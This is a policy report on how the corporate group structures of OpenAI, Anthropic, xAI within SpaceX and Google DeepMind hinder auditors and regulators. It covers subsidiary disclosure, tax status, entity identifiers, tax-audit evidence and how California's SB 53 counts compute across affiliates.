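# How corporate group structure obstructs the auditing of frontier AI developers

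## Corporate groups and how AI developers are organised

Leading AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are each legally a corporate group or part of one. A corporate group is a parent company and all the companies it controls, directly or through others. One company in the group may employ the researchers and another may sign the contracts with customers, while the chips may belong to a separate entity owned by outside investors. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have placed duties on the developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, and outside auditors now examine how these developers train, test and release their models. Each duty or audit must apply to a specific party, often a single company, and it then doesn't cover what the other companies know or own.

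### Legal entities, control and the edge of the group

A legal entity is a company or similar body that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. American developers mostly use corporations, whose owners hold shares, and limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners hold membership interests. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a public benefit corporation (PBC) at or near the top of the group. A PBC's directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' returns.

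Corporations and LLCs both give their owners limited liability, which means the owners ordinarily risk only the money they put in. If a subsidiary loses a lawsuit and cannot pay, the winner usually cannot collect from the parent. Legal separation also limits access to evidence. In US litigation, as the law firm Finnegan explains, a court usually cannot force a subsidiary to hand over its parent's documents, because the subsidiary does not control them. An order addressed to the parent can reach the documents of both companies, since a parent can generally obtain documents from a company it owns outright. An investigator who serves the wrong entity may therefore get a truthful answer that contains little of the information sought.

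A subsidiary is an entity that another entity controls, and the ultimate parent is the entity at the top of the chain of control. An entity's affiliates are those that control it, those it controls, and those that share a controller with it. For example, according to a news story that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted, xAI makes lease payments to Musk Industries LLC, a private company that Elon Musk owns. Musk also controls SpaceX, which owns xAI, so Musk Industries is an affiliate of xAI even though it is outside the SpaceX group.

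All these definitions depend on control, which is the power to direct an entity. A person can direct a company by holding most of the votes, by choosing most of the board, by contract, or by influence that no document records. Each law has its own test for control, so the same company can be inside the group under one law and outside it under another. A rule's group boundary is the line between the entities it counts as part of the group and those it does not.

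Accountants draw such a line when they consolidate, which means adding up the figures of all the entities inside it as if they were one company and cancelling out their sales to each other. Prospectuses also refer to the group as if it were one company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, uses "SpaceX" to mean the parent and its consolidated subsidiaries together. This suits investors, who are buying a share of the whole group, but an auditor who reads in such a document that "we" trained a model still does not know which entity trained it.

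A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up for a single asset or financing, and it is often designed to fall outside the developer's corporate group. Investors in a vehicle that owns only chips have a claim on those chips and need not worry about the developer's other debts. The developer gets to use the chips without paying for them up front.

### Ordinary reasons for having many entities

Most of this complexity has ordinary explanations. A company that hires abroad often wants a local employer to handle payroll and labour law. Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice*, which covers staff in Europe, Japan and South Korea, listed eight group entities: the American parent, an Irish company, one each in Switzerland, France, Japan and Germany, and two whose names differ only by a comma, Anthropic Limited and Anthropic, Limited. The entity that engages a worker shares responsibility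 with the parent for that worker's personal data. In some countries Anthropic also uses outside "employers of record", firms that sign the employment contract, so a worker may have no employment contract with any Anthropic entity. Pay can also run through a local company. Anthropic granted share awards worth €8.4 million through its Dublin operation ahead of its stock-market listing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic's Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026).

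Local law requires each local company to produce its own paperwork. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 name four directors, a company secretary and an independent auditor for that company. The British register entry, Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)*, lists the company's incorporation date of 19 January 2023 and its deadlines for filing accounts. These public records are useful, but each covers only one company. An auditor checking the accounts of an Irish sales or support company has no reason to ask how its American parent trained its model.

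Finance is another motive, and it can separate legal ownership of chips from their use, as it did at xAI. According to the account that MEXC reposted, xAI obtained AI infrastructure through lease deals with the investment firm Valor, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guaranteed the payments. SpaceX paid $885 million under these arrangements in 2025 and another $857 million in the first two months of 2026. Some of the deals were classed as "failed sale-leasebacks". In a sale and leaseback, a company sells an asset and rents it back. The deal "fails" when accounting rules do not recognise the sale, and the seller must then record the money as debt. SpaceX accordingly recorded billions of dollars of obligations on its balance sheet. This accounting treatment disregards the legal form of the deals, so a rule based only on who holds title to the chips would give a different result.

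A group may also choose its structure for tax reasons. It may book sales or hold patents in a country with low tax rates, or set up a subsidiary as an LLC rather than a corporation because an LLC can count as part of its owner for US income tax.

### What an audit of an AI developer has to establish

An audit of how a developer builds and releases models has to find out who trained each model, what compute they used (the processors and the number of arithmetic operations performed), and what went wrong. It also has to find out who is accountable, which requires both someone who owes the legal duty and someone with the money to pay for a breach.

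If a developer is a single company, one right of access covers all the records that bear on these questions. In a group, the training logs may belong to a research company and the chip leases to a financing vehicle, while customers' complaints go to whichever company sold the service. The parent may hold the insurance and most of the cash. An auditor with full access to the sales company could read all its records without learning how many operations were used to train the model.

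An invented group of six entities makes the problem concrete. Parent owns all of four companies and a fifth of another.

| Entity | Owners | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Its shareholders | Owns the other companies' shares | – |
| Research LLC | Parent, 100% | Pretrains a model: the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data | 8×10^25 operations; no outside revenue |
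| Tuning LLC | Parent, 100% | Trains the same model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers | 4×10^25 operations |
| Services Inc. | Parent, 100% | Sells access to the model | $9.8 billion revenue |
| Europe Ltd | Parent, 100% | Sells access in Europe | $200 million revenue; $50 million assets |
| Chips LLC | Parent, 20%; investors, 80% | Owns processors and leases all of them to Research LLC | – |

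Training the finished model took 8×10^25 + 4×10^25 = 1.2×10^26 operations. California and New York law use the term "frontier developer" only for a person that trained, or began to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Neither Research LLC nor Tuning LLC exceeded that number alone. Research LLC, which did two thirds of the training, has no customers. Nearly all the revenue goes to Services Inc., which did no training. Europe Ltd, on its own, is a mid-sized software reseller.

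Chips LLC is the hard case because whether it belongs to the group depends on the rule used. It is outside the group if the rule requires majority ownership, but inside if a 10% stake is enough. A test of practical influence could go either way, since Parent has only a minority stake but its subsidiary Research LLC is Chips LLC's only customer. Nothing about these six companies is unusual, and an outsider could misunderstand how they are related even if nobody in them lied or hid anything.

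### OpenAI

OpenAI's chain is longer than the invented one. *OpenAI corporate structure*, a November 2025 chart by Domdomegg on Wikimedia Commons, is based largely on a disclosure of corporate parents that OpenAI's entities filed that month in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against the company. The main line runs as follows.

| Entity | Earlier name | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI, Inc. (until October 2025) | A nonprofit with its own board |
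| OpenAI Group PBC | – | The Foundation holds 26%, Microsoft roughly 27% |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | – | OpenAI Group PBC |
| OAI Corporation | OAI Corporation, LLC (until September 2023) | OpenAI Holdings, LLC |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | – | OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global HoldCo, Inc. |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | OpenAI L.P. (until January 2023) | OpenAI Global, LLC |
| OpenAI, L.L.C. | – | OpenAI OpCo, LLC |

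The Foundation has a smaller stake than Microsoft, but it has powers that do not come from the size of its stake. Under an agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, and as long as it does, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or sell its material assets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) also reported that the Foundation shares all but one board member with the company. A control test based on equity would cover both the Foundation and Microsoft if the threshold were 25%, but neither if it were 50%.

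Company names also cause problems. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that defined "OpenAI" by six names. Two of them, OpenAI, Inc. and OpenAI, LP, are former names of the Foundation and OpenAI OpCo, which are also on the list, so the six names refer to only four entities. The list omits OpenAI Group PBC, which heads the whole business, and OpenAI, L.L.C., which is at the bottom of the chain. The subpoena still covers both because its definition includes all parent companies, subsidiaries and corporate affiliates of the named entities.

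Official documents about the same entity can disagree. In OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form that California requires of LLCs involved in political campaigns, an OpenAI officer certified under penalty of perjury that OpenAI Global, LLC holds 99% of OpenAI OpCo. The form lists the members of OpenAI Global as Microsoft Corporation and OAI Corporation. The court disclosure from two months earlier listed OpenAI Global's parents as OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global HoldCo, Inc., and listed Microsoft as holding a financial interest of 10% or more. Ownership may have changed in between, or the two documents may count different things as membership. OpenAI's website describes Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% as a holding in OpenAI Group, several levels above OpenAI Global. The public record does not show whether this stake and the membership in OpenAI Global are separate holdings or two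 descriptions of the same one.

Some entities outside the main chain of ownership have a less clear place in the group. Aestas Management Company, LLC, a vehicle through which current and former employees hold equity, told the court that it has no parent corporation. Yet a securities filing lists its executive officer and director as OpenAI GP, L.L.C., a subsidiary of OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI therefore manages Aestas without being its parent. Aestas's former name, OpenAI Holdings, LP, differs only in the final abbreviation from OpenAI Holdings, LLC, which is a different entity. The company at the top of OpenAI's Startup Fund also declared no parent, and at least six special-purpose vehicles sit below it.

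The chart is least complete on compute. OpenAI reportedly holds 40% of Stargate LLC, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX, but Domdomegg could not establish which OpenAI entity owns the stake. The Delaware register lists a company called OpenAI Infra Holdings, but Domdomegg guessed its link to the other OpenAI companies from its name. These gaps make it hard to tell which company has the processors. Domdomegg also inferred the parent companies of several foreign subsidiaries. The chart is a volunteer's work and its guesses are carefully marked, but an auditor would want the court filing itself.

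### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026 by a merger in two steps. The terms are in SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated 31 January. SpaceX first formed two empty subsidiaries in Nevada, K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC.

In the first merger, K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., the company at the top of xAI. The empty subsidiary ceased to exist, and X.AI Holdings Corp. became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. Its former shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, although people who worked for the company could choose $75.46 in cash per share instead for some of their stock.

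The second merger followed immediately and combined X.AI Holdings Corp. into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. This time the old xAI corporation ceased to exist, and the LLC survived and took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

The stated purpose of this design was to make the two mergers count as one "reorganization" under the US tax code, which generally lets shareholders exchange their shares without paying tax immediately. It also leaves auditors with a confusing paper trail. A contract or safety document that X.AI Holdings Corp. signed in January 2026 names a company that no longer exists and has been replaced by an entity with almost the same name but a different legal type. Merger law determines what that means for someone with a claim against the old company.

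In its prospectus, SpaceX recast its financial statements for all the periods shown to include X.AI Holdings Corp. and X Holdings Corp., which owns the social network X and which xAI had acquired in March 2025. It did so because Musk had controlled all of the companies throughout. The recast figures for 2025 therefore show xAI as part of SpaceX, although SpaceX did not own it until 2 February 2026. This gives investors comparable figures, but anyone who used them to work out which company ran a given model in 2025 would get it wrong.

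Management also crosses entity boundaries. According to an organisation chart from The Information, by May 2026 SpaceX senior vice president Michael Nicolls was in charge of xAI, and every xAI co-founder except Musk had left. When an executive of one entity runs another, it becomes hard to say which entity the executive's knowledge should be attributed to.

The group is simpler at the top, where SpaceX is the ultimate parent and Musk controls it by almost any test. SpaceX's shares have traded publicly since 12 June 2026 (SpaceX, *Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Before the offering, SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes afterwards, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each.

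### Anthropic

It is harder to say who controls Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The listed company is Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware corporation that raised $81 billion in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two bodies with different powers over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The Founder LLC, a limited liability company formed by the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither body's special shares carry any right to profits.

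Who controls Anthropic depends on the test. The trust does if the test is board seats, but the Founder LLC does if the test is votes, and Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules. If the test were a majority share of the profits, neither body's special stock would count. Whether Anthropic, PBC is the ultimate parent of its own group also depends on which law is being applied.

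Lower in the group, the entity that a customer deals with depends on the product and the terms. Under the version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) effective from October of that year, the user's contract is with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, and the company's affiliates are not parties to it. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers contract with Anthropic, PBC. The Irish company's name has a comma in the consumer terms but not in the staff privacy notice. Because the group also lists both Anthropic Limited and Anthropic, Limited, a name alone is a poor way to identify an entity, and an auditor needs registration numbers.

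Much of the hardware lies outside the group. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. One of the suppliers is SpaceX, which also owns a competitor. According to a summary by the investment firm InterCapital, which cites SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to the Colossus computing clusters, under an agreement that runs until May 2029 and that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Anthropic also gets capacity from Amazon and Google. In the invented group, Parent is a minority owner of Chips LLC, but SpaceX is only a supplier to Anthropic. Its machine records would therefore fall outside an audit of Anthropic under any definition of a corporate group, unless a contract or a separate legal duty brought them in.

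### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of a much older and larger group. Google (2026) stated in a document for the US Supreme Court that Google LLC is a subsidiary of XXVI Holdings Inc., which is a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet Inc. The document concerned a patent dispute and does not mention Google DeepMind.

"Google DeepMind" is primarily the name of an organisational unit. Google created it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with its own research team, Google Brain. Such a unit can draw its staff from several legal entities and run its models on machines owned by others. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name on a research paper or a model's safety report which company employed the researchers or would be the defendant in a lawsuit.

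Such questions are slow to answer because the surrounding group is large. The Currency's *Google's corporate structure in Ireland* (2023) charted more than twenty companies in and around the Irish part alone. Google Cloud EMEA Ltd is recognisable as a Google company from its name, but Raiden, Moonville and Tiscan are not.

### Subsidiary lists in securities filings

An obvious place to look for a group's members is Exhibit 21, the list of subsidiaries that a company with publicly traded shares in the United States attaches to its annual report. However, under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, the company can omit subsidiaries that, combined, would not amount to a "significant subsidiary". Roughly speaking, a subsidiary is significant if it accounts for more than 10% of the group's assets or income.

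The rule would keep Services Inc. on the invented group's list. Parent could probably leave Europe Ltd off, since it brings in only 2% of the $10 billion that the two sales companies earn together. Parent might also be able to omit Tuning LLC if it rents its computers, owns little and sells nothing to outsiders, even though Tuning LLC's 4×10^25 operations took the model past 10^26. Chips LLC would not appear in any case, unless Parent controlled it by some means other than its 20% stake. The SEC wrote its test for investors, and a subsidiary without assets or income matters little to them.

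Google and Oracle have shown how many subsidiaries the rule allows companies to omit. Google's *List of Subsidiaries of Registrant*, filed in 2009, named dozens, including Android, Inc. and DoubleClick Holding Corp. According to the abstract of a 2013 academic paper, quoted by the campaign group Tax Justice Network (2014), 98% of Google's subsidiaries and 99% of Oracle's disappeared from the exhibits between 2009 and 2010. The researchers searched public company registers in March 2012 and found that at least 65% of the missing subsidiaries had still been active when the companies made their 2010 filings. This figure is a minimum because many registers are hard to search.

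According to a press article reposted on the investors' forum Mutual Fund Observer, Google cut its list of subsidiaries from more than 100 to two, both Irish, and Oracle went from more than 400 to eight. FedEx cut its list from more than 150 to 23, so the practice was not limited to software companies. A forum post is a weak source, and the article dates Oracle's cut somewhat later than the academic paper does, but the two agree on the scale.

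None of this proves that anyone broke the rule. *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (2018) compared the public lists with what multinational companies had told the US tax authority in confidence about where their foreign subsidiaries were. It found that outright nondisclosure was uncommon and that, for most purposes, the lists were a reasonable guide to where significant subsidiaries are. This is consistent with the Google and Oracle figures, because a company can obey the rule in full and still name almost none of its subsidiaries. But the study concerns countries and financial weight, while an AI auditor is looking for small entities that did important work, and a fully compliant list may not help to find them.

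### Whether any developer has split itself up to avoid oversight

None of the filings and reports described above shows a developer dividing itself into separate companies to escape an AI law or an auditor. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, because a company with that motive would be unlikely to disclose it in a prospectus.

A wish to stay under the thresholds in California's and New York's frontier AI laws cannot explain OpenAI's structure, because most of its main chain was in place by the end of 2023, well before the laws were enacted in late 2025. The SpaceX merger came after both laws, but it brought companies together under one parent. Anthropic's foreign subsidiaries appear to be local employers and contracting parties, as the privacy notice suggests.

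The closest thing to a counterexample involves oversight by OpenAI's own nonprofit, not by a regulator or outside auditor. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI at first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. This would have cut a link between existing entities without creating new ones that could shield the business from scrutiny. The plan did not go through in that form. The Delaware Attorney General reviewed the transaction for more than a year before issuing a statement of no objection, and the nonprofit kept its approval rights over the public benefit corporation under the agreement with California.

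## Tax status and identification numbers

A wholly owned American LLC is a separate company under state law, but it usually counts as part of its owner for federal income tax. Tax lawyers call an LLC treated this way a disregarded entity. Such an LLC is harder to audit because its records may carry its owner's tax number, its own number or no number.

### How an LLC becomes a disregarded entity

The US Treasury's "check-the-box" rules let many businesses choose their federal tax classification by filing Form 8832. *Classification of certain business entities*, the regulation as published on the government's eCFR website, sets the classification of businesses that don't file. By default, a domestic LLC is a disregarded entity if it has one owner and a partnership if it has two or more, while a foreign company whose owners all have limited liability is a corporation.

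The table applies these defaults to the invented group, assuming that Parent is an American corporation. An employer identification number (EIN) is the tax number the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives an entity.

| Entity | Default status for US income tax | EIN on its income tax records | Needs its own EIN? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Corporation | Its own | Yes |
| Research LLC | Disregarded | Parent's | Yes, to pay its researchers |
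| Tuning LLC | Disregarded | Parent's | Not if it has no employees and owes no excise tax |
| Services Inc. | Corporation | Its own | Yes |
| Europe Ltd | Corporation | Its own, if it has to file in the US | Only for US filings |
| Chips LLC | Partnership | Its own | Yes |

For income tax purposes, Research LLC and Tuning LLC are divisions of Parent. Parent's return reports the combined income and expenses of all three companies. It leaves out payments among them, because the tax rules treat these as transfers inside one company. If Research LLC pays Tuning LLC $300 million for the reinforcement learning, neither company has income or a deduction from the payment, and an auditor could not tell from Parent's income tax return that a second company did part of the training.

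A company's tax status can change while its work stays the same. If Parent sold 1% of Tuning LLC to an investor, Tuning LLC would become a partnership and have to file its own return. A company can also elect a status that takes effect up to 75 days before it files the form, so an auditor who asks about the company's status on a given date may get a different answer two months later.

Some LLCs need an EIN even though they file no income tax return. According to the IRS, a disregarded LLC must use its own name and EIN for payroll taxes and certain excise taxes. It may also get an EIN because a bank or state tax law requires one. For income tax, it generally uses its owner's number, including on the forms that report payments to other businesses. Research LLC therefore uses its own number for payroll and Parent's for income tax. If Research LLC's staff also do Tuning LLC's work, Tuning LLC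 may have no federal tax number, even though it did a third of the training.

### A disregarded entity still exists in law

A company that is "disregarded" for federal tax still exists as a legal entity. When the Treasury published the check-the-box rules in the Federal Register (1996), it explained that whether an organisation counts as an entity for federal tax is a question of tax law only. The answer does not change the owners' rights and obligations under local law.

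A disregarded LLC can sign a lease, hold a data centre permit, and own chips or a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Its owner still has limited liability. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* inferred from state filings and press reports that the LLC that survived the SpaceX–xAI merger is probably disregarded. An auditor who lists group companies from income tax returns will leave out such LLCs, which may be the companies that hold the model.

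### Joining records about the same company

An auditor has to combine records from many offices and suppliers, and these use different numbers for the same company.

| Identifier | Who issues it | Why it may fail to identify the company |
|---|---|---|
| EIN | IRS | Several companies may use one owner's number, and a disregarded LLC may have none |
| State file number | The state where the company was formed | It is unique only within that state, and other states issue their own numbers when the company registers there |
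| Securities filer number (CIK) | Securities and Exchange Commission | A subsidiary that files nothing with the SEC usually has none |
| Legal entity identifier (LEI) | Organisations accredited by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) | Many companies have never needed one, and some let theirs lapse |

Some registers have fields for more than one of these numbers. Tesseract Academy (2026) found that each of the 981,355 entity records in the SEC's register had a field for an LEI as well as a CIK. A field can be blank, though, and the LEI register covered only 358,275 US entities in August 2026.

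Suppose an auditor of the invented group has Parent's income tax return, Research LLC's payroll filings, and a cloud provider's billing record for the computers that Tuning LLC rented. The auditor also has the lease under which Research LLC uses the chips, and the training log for those chips. The cloud provider asked for a tax number when Tuning LLC opened its account, and Tuning LLC gave Parent's. Neither the lease nor the log contains a tax number.

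An auditor who matches these records by EIN will link the cloud bill to Parent's tax return. The 4×10^25 operations then appear to be Parent's work, though Parent only holds shares. Research LLC's payroll filings match nothing else, so it looks like an unrelated employer. The lease and the log have no EIN, so the auditor misses them and the other 8×10^25 operations, which are two thirds of the training. Matching by name would avoid these errors but cause others, since names change and can be nearly identical, as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

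The auditor can do better by starting with a list of companies and attaching the records to it. The list has one row for each legal entity, identified by the place where it was formed and its file number there. Each row gives every name the company has used, with dates, each owner's share, and any CIK or LEI. Separate columns hold the company's own EIN and the EIN it uses for income tax. The list shows that three companies use Parent's EIN, so the auditor checks the customer's name on the cloud contract, which is Tuning LLC. The auditor traces the lease to Research LLC and Chips LLC. Research LLC and Tuning LLC are connected by ownership through Parent, and their computing operations total 1.2×10^26. The link to Chips LLC is the lease and a 20% stake.

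The dates are needed because identification numbers change too. A company keeps its EIN when its tax status changes, according to the text of Form 8832 reproduced in Aaron Hall's *Tax Form 8832 Default Rules and Definitions*. But a disregarded LLC that never had an EIN must apply for one when it becomes a partnership or corporation, instead of using its owner's. After the sale of 1% to an investor, Tuning LLC's old records would be under Parent's number and its new ones under its own.

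An outsider could not build this list from public sources alone, because state registers often omit owners and US law generally keeps tax returns confidential. The group has to supply the list, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. The auditor can still check the list against leases and payroll files and follow up on any company that appears in them but not on the list.

### Parent records in the LEI system

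The LEI looks like a ready-made solution because it identifies a single legal entity worldwide and comes with a record of that entity's parents. *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2025) explains that a company reports both its direct parent, which is the lowest-level company that includes the reporting company in its consolidated accounts, and its ultimate parent, which is the highest-level one.

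The system's Regulatory Oversight Committee, the group of public authorities that sets its policy, chose to follow accounting rules. GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* gives the reasons: these rules apply to companies of every kind, have become more alike across countries, and produce statements that outside auditors review. The committee accepted that the rules have a different purpose, informing investors. Parent's four wholly owned subsidiaries would name it as their parent if they had LEIs. Chips LLC would do so only if Parent consolidated it, which a 20% stake alone does not normally require.

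The subsidiary does the reporting, and it may also leave out its parent for permitted reasons. Under GLEIF's *Reporting Exceptions Format Version 2.1* (2021), one accepted reason is that the parent does not consent to have an LEI. A company may also report that it has no parent, or that the information is not public. According to A-Team Insight, the committee decided in June 2021 to merge five reasons into the "not public" category. The register therefore no longer shows whether a company is withholding its parent's name because a law forbids disclosure or because disclosure would be harmful.

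GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report August 2026* (2026) counted 3,416,672 LEI records, of which 141,155, or about 4%, had a parent relationship. It classed 3,210,747 records, about 94%, as having complete parent information, which is possible only if a record can count as complete by giving a permitted reason for naming no parent. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a "complete" record names a parent. Many companies belong to individuals and have no corporate parent to report, so the 4% does not measure concealment. About 35% of all records had also lapsed, meaning that nobody had recently confirmed they were still correct.

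GLEIF ran a pilot that used language models to extract lists of subsidiaries from annual reports. Manolova reports that the pilot found about as many companies as manual review did, and often some that the reviewers had missed. But the models cannot recover a subsidiary that the annual report omits, and the securities rules let companies leave out small ones.

### Evidence from tax audits

US tax authorities have decades of experience with hard-to-trace groups, mostly partnerships. A partnership usually pays no income tax itself. It divides its income among its partners, who pay the tax, and files a Schedule K-1 form for each of them. A partner can be another partnership, so income may pass through many tiers before it reaches someone who owes tax on it.

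Cooper, McClelland and colleagues (2016), in *Business in the United States*, tried to trace partnership income to its final owners using the government's own files. They linked 3.6 million partnership returns for 2011 to 25.5 million K-1s through a document number that the IRS gives each filing. They then used an algorithm to follow the money through each tier of partnerships until it reached an owner that was not a partnership. About 20% of the income went to partners they could not classify, and 15% was in circular structures, in which partnerships own one another. These categories overlap, and together they accounted for 30% of partnership income, or $200 billion.

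The researchers could not link the income in circular structures to a single partnership that had first earned it, which is different from not knowing who owned it. An auditor who knows that Parent owns a model, but not which subsidiary trained it, has a similar problem. Other income was unclassified because identification numbers could not be matched, as with partners that had a valid EIN but no matching business tax return. A disregarded LLC that gave a partnership the EIN it uses for payroll could fall into this category, because it files no income tax return of its own.

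Cooper and colleagues worked from files and could not question anyone. IRS auditors can, but they have not done much better with the largest partnerships. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, held six focus groups with IRS auditors for *Large Partnerships* (2014). The auditors described difficulty finding the source of income within multiple tiers. It could also take them months to identify the partner entitled to represent the partnership in the audit, which counted against a three-year limit. Congress changed the law in 2015, and partnerships must now designate a representative.

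GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) looked at partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners, including partners in higher tiers. Their number rose from 2,979 in 2002 to 20,052 in 2019. Over the same period, the number with 20 or more tiers rose from 36 to more than 6,000, or 31% of the 2019 total. The IRS audited 54 of the 2019 returns. On average, more than 80% of audits for 2010 to 2018 ended with no change to the return, twice the rate for large corporations. When auditors did change a return, the average adjustment was $264,000 in the taxpayer's favour.

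These results fit the theory that layered structures prevent effective audits, but they don't prove it. IRS officials blamed the low audit rate on budget cuts, and the agency's examination and collection staff shrank by almost 30% between 2007 and 2019. GAO also found that the IRS hadn't used representative samples to build the models it used to choose returns, so auditors may have spent time on returns with little wrong.

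*The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), strengthened the case for blaming a lack of resources. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy. Finding these discrepancies did not require tracing owners. The IRS got no reply from 163 partnerships and rejected the replies of another 182. It then decided not to examine any of them over their responses, because it lacked the staff and too little of the three-year limit remained. The examination rate for partnerships with $10 million or more in assets fell from 2.7% for 2011 to less than 0.1% for 2023.

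*The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures* (Hess, Black and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of complexity. The study mapped nearly all US partnerships from 2013 to 2015 and scored each one on features such as the number of partners and the length of its ownership chain. About 80% were simple, with individuals as direct owners. Among partnerships that the IRS audited, the more complex ones were two percentage points, or 4%, less likely to owe extra tax, but they owed larger amounts when they did. Audits of complex partnerships produced about $20 of assessed tax for each dollar spent, twice the return on audits of simple ones.

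The study also found that audits of complex partnerships were more often very short or very long. Many closed quickly with no extra tax, while the long ones led to larger assessments. This suggests that layers slow audits and make auditors more likely to stop early, but that auditors who continue can find a great deal. However, the average complex partnership in the study had only two tiers, while GAO's much worse figures come from partnerships that often have twenty or more. Both studies count only what auditors found, so they miss any evasion that layers hid completely.

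### The Form 5472 rule

In 2016 the Treasury addressed a reporting gap for foreign-owned American LLCs that the tax rules disregarded. It did so without changing how the income tax treated them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Increased Tax Reporting Requirements for Domestic Disregarded Entities* explains that, before the change, sometimes neither the LLC nor its owner had to file any US return. The IRS might then have no record of what the LLC did.

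The new rule, the IRS's *Treatment of Certain Domestic Entities Disregarded as Separate From Their Owners* (2016), treats such an LLC as a corporation for reporting and record-keeping, but still as part of its owner for income tax. It applies when one foreign person owns the whole LLC, directly or through other disregarded entities. The LLC must file Form 5472, which lists its transactions with its owner and other related parties, and keep records to support it. JD Supra pointed out that filing the form requires an EIN. The penalty for not filing was $10,000 when the rule came out.

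The drafters closed some obvious loopholes in the rule. Ordinary foreign-owned corporations are exempt from the record-keeping duties if they have less than $10 million in US gross receipts or if their dealings with foreign related parties are small, but disregarded LLCs cannot use these exceptions. They must also report money that the owner puts in or takes out, including when the company is formed or wound up.

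In one of the rule's examples, a foreign corporation, W, owns two LLCs, X and Y, which together own a third, Z. When Z makes a payment to Y, Z and Y must each report it, although income tax law treats the money as never having left W. The rule does not apply to Research LLC and Tuning LLC because Parent is American. If Parent were foreign, each would likewise have to report the $300 million payment for reinforcement learning.

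Legislators could use the same technique for AI. A law could require every company that trains a frontier model, holds its weights or owns the chips to register under its own number and report transfers of compute or weights to affiliates. It could cover small companies too, without changing their tax treatment. The Treasury had already used the technique domestically, making disregarded LLCs responsible for their own payroll taxes from 2009. The 2016 rule drew no written comments or requests for a hearing, and the IRS estimated the record-keeping burden at about ten hours a year. An AI rule would probably meet more resistance, because details of training runs are commercially sensitive and the companies affected can afford lobbyists.

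### Where the comparison with tax breaks down

Income tax rules treat Research LLC and Tuning LLC as part of Parent, so the IRS gets the combined total but not a breakdown by company. Under a frontier AI law that applies to each legal person separately, the regulator may never see the total. Disregarded tax status would not help Research LLC avoid such a law, because it is still a separate legal person.

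Money is also easier to check than compute. A partnership must by law allocate all of its income to its partners, so the K-1s should add up to the figure on the partnership's return. In the 2011 data, they accounted for 98.2% of ordinary business income. Developers don't file two sets of compute records that can be checked against each other, so an auditor who finds 8×10^25 operations cannot tell from the paperwork that another 4×10^25 are missing.

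In other respects, an AI auditor has an easier job. The IRS has too few staff to audit most of the hundreds of thousands of large partnership returns, but there are so few frontier developers that someone could examine all of them every year. Most large partnerships are in finance or real estate, and their income may be split among thousands of owners in shares that change from year to year. By contrast, OpenAI's main chain has seven levels, and most of the links below OpenAI Group PBC are between parent and subsidiary. The IRS's very low audit rates are therefore a poor guide to what AI auditors could achieve. However, AI auditors could still lose months looking for the right person to deal with, as IRS auditors did, because a developer's group can cause that delay with far fewer than twenty tiers.

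## Counting training compute across several entities

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, adds up revenue across a corporate group but counts only the compute that "the person" used. If a group splits the training of one model between two companies, the law may therefore cover none of the group's companies.

### California's revenue test and compute test

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) contains three definitions, each built on the one before.

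| Term | Threshold | Whose figures count |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies" |
| Frontier developer | Enough computing power to meet the frontier model threshold | What "the person has used, or intends to use" for that model |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | The frontier developer "together with its affiliates" |

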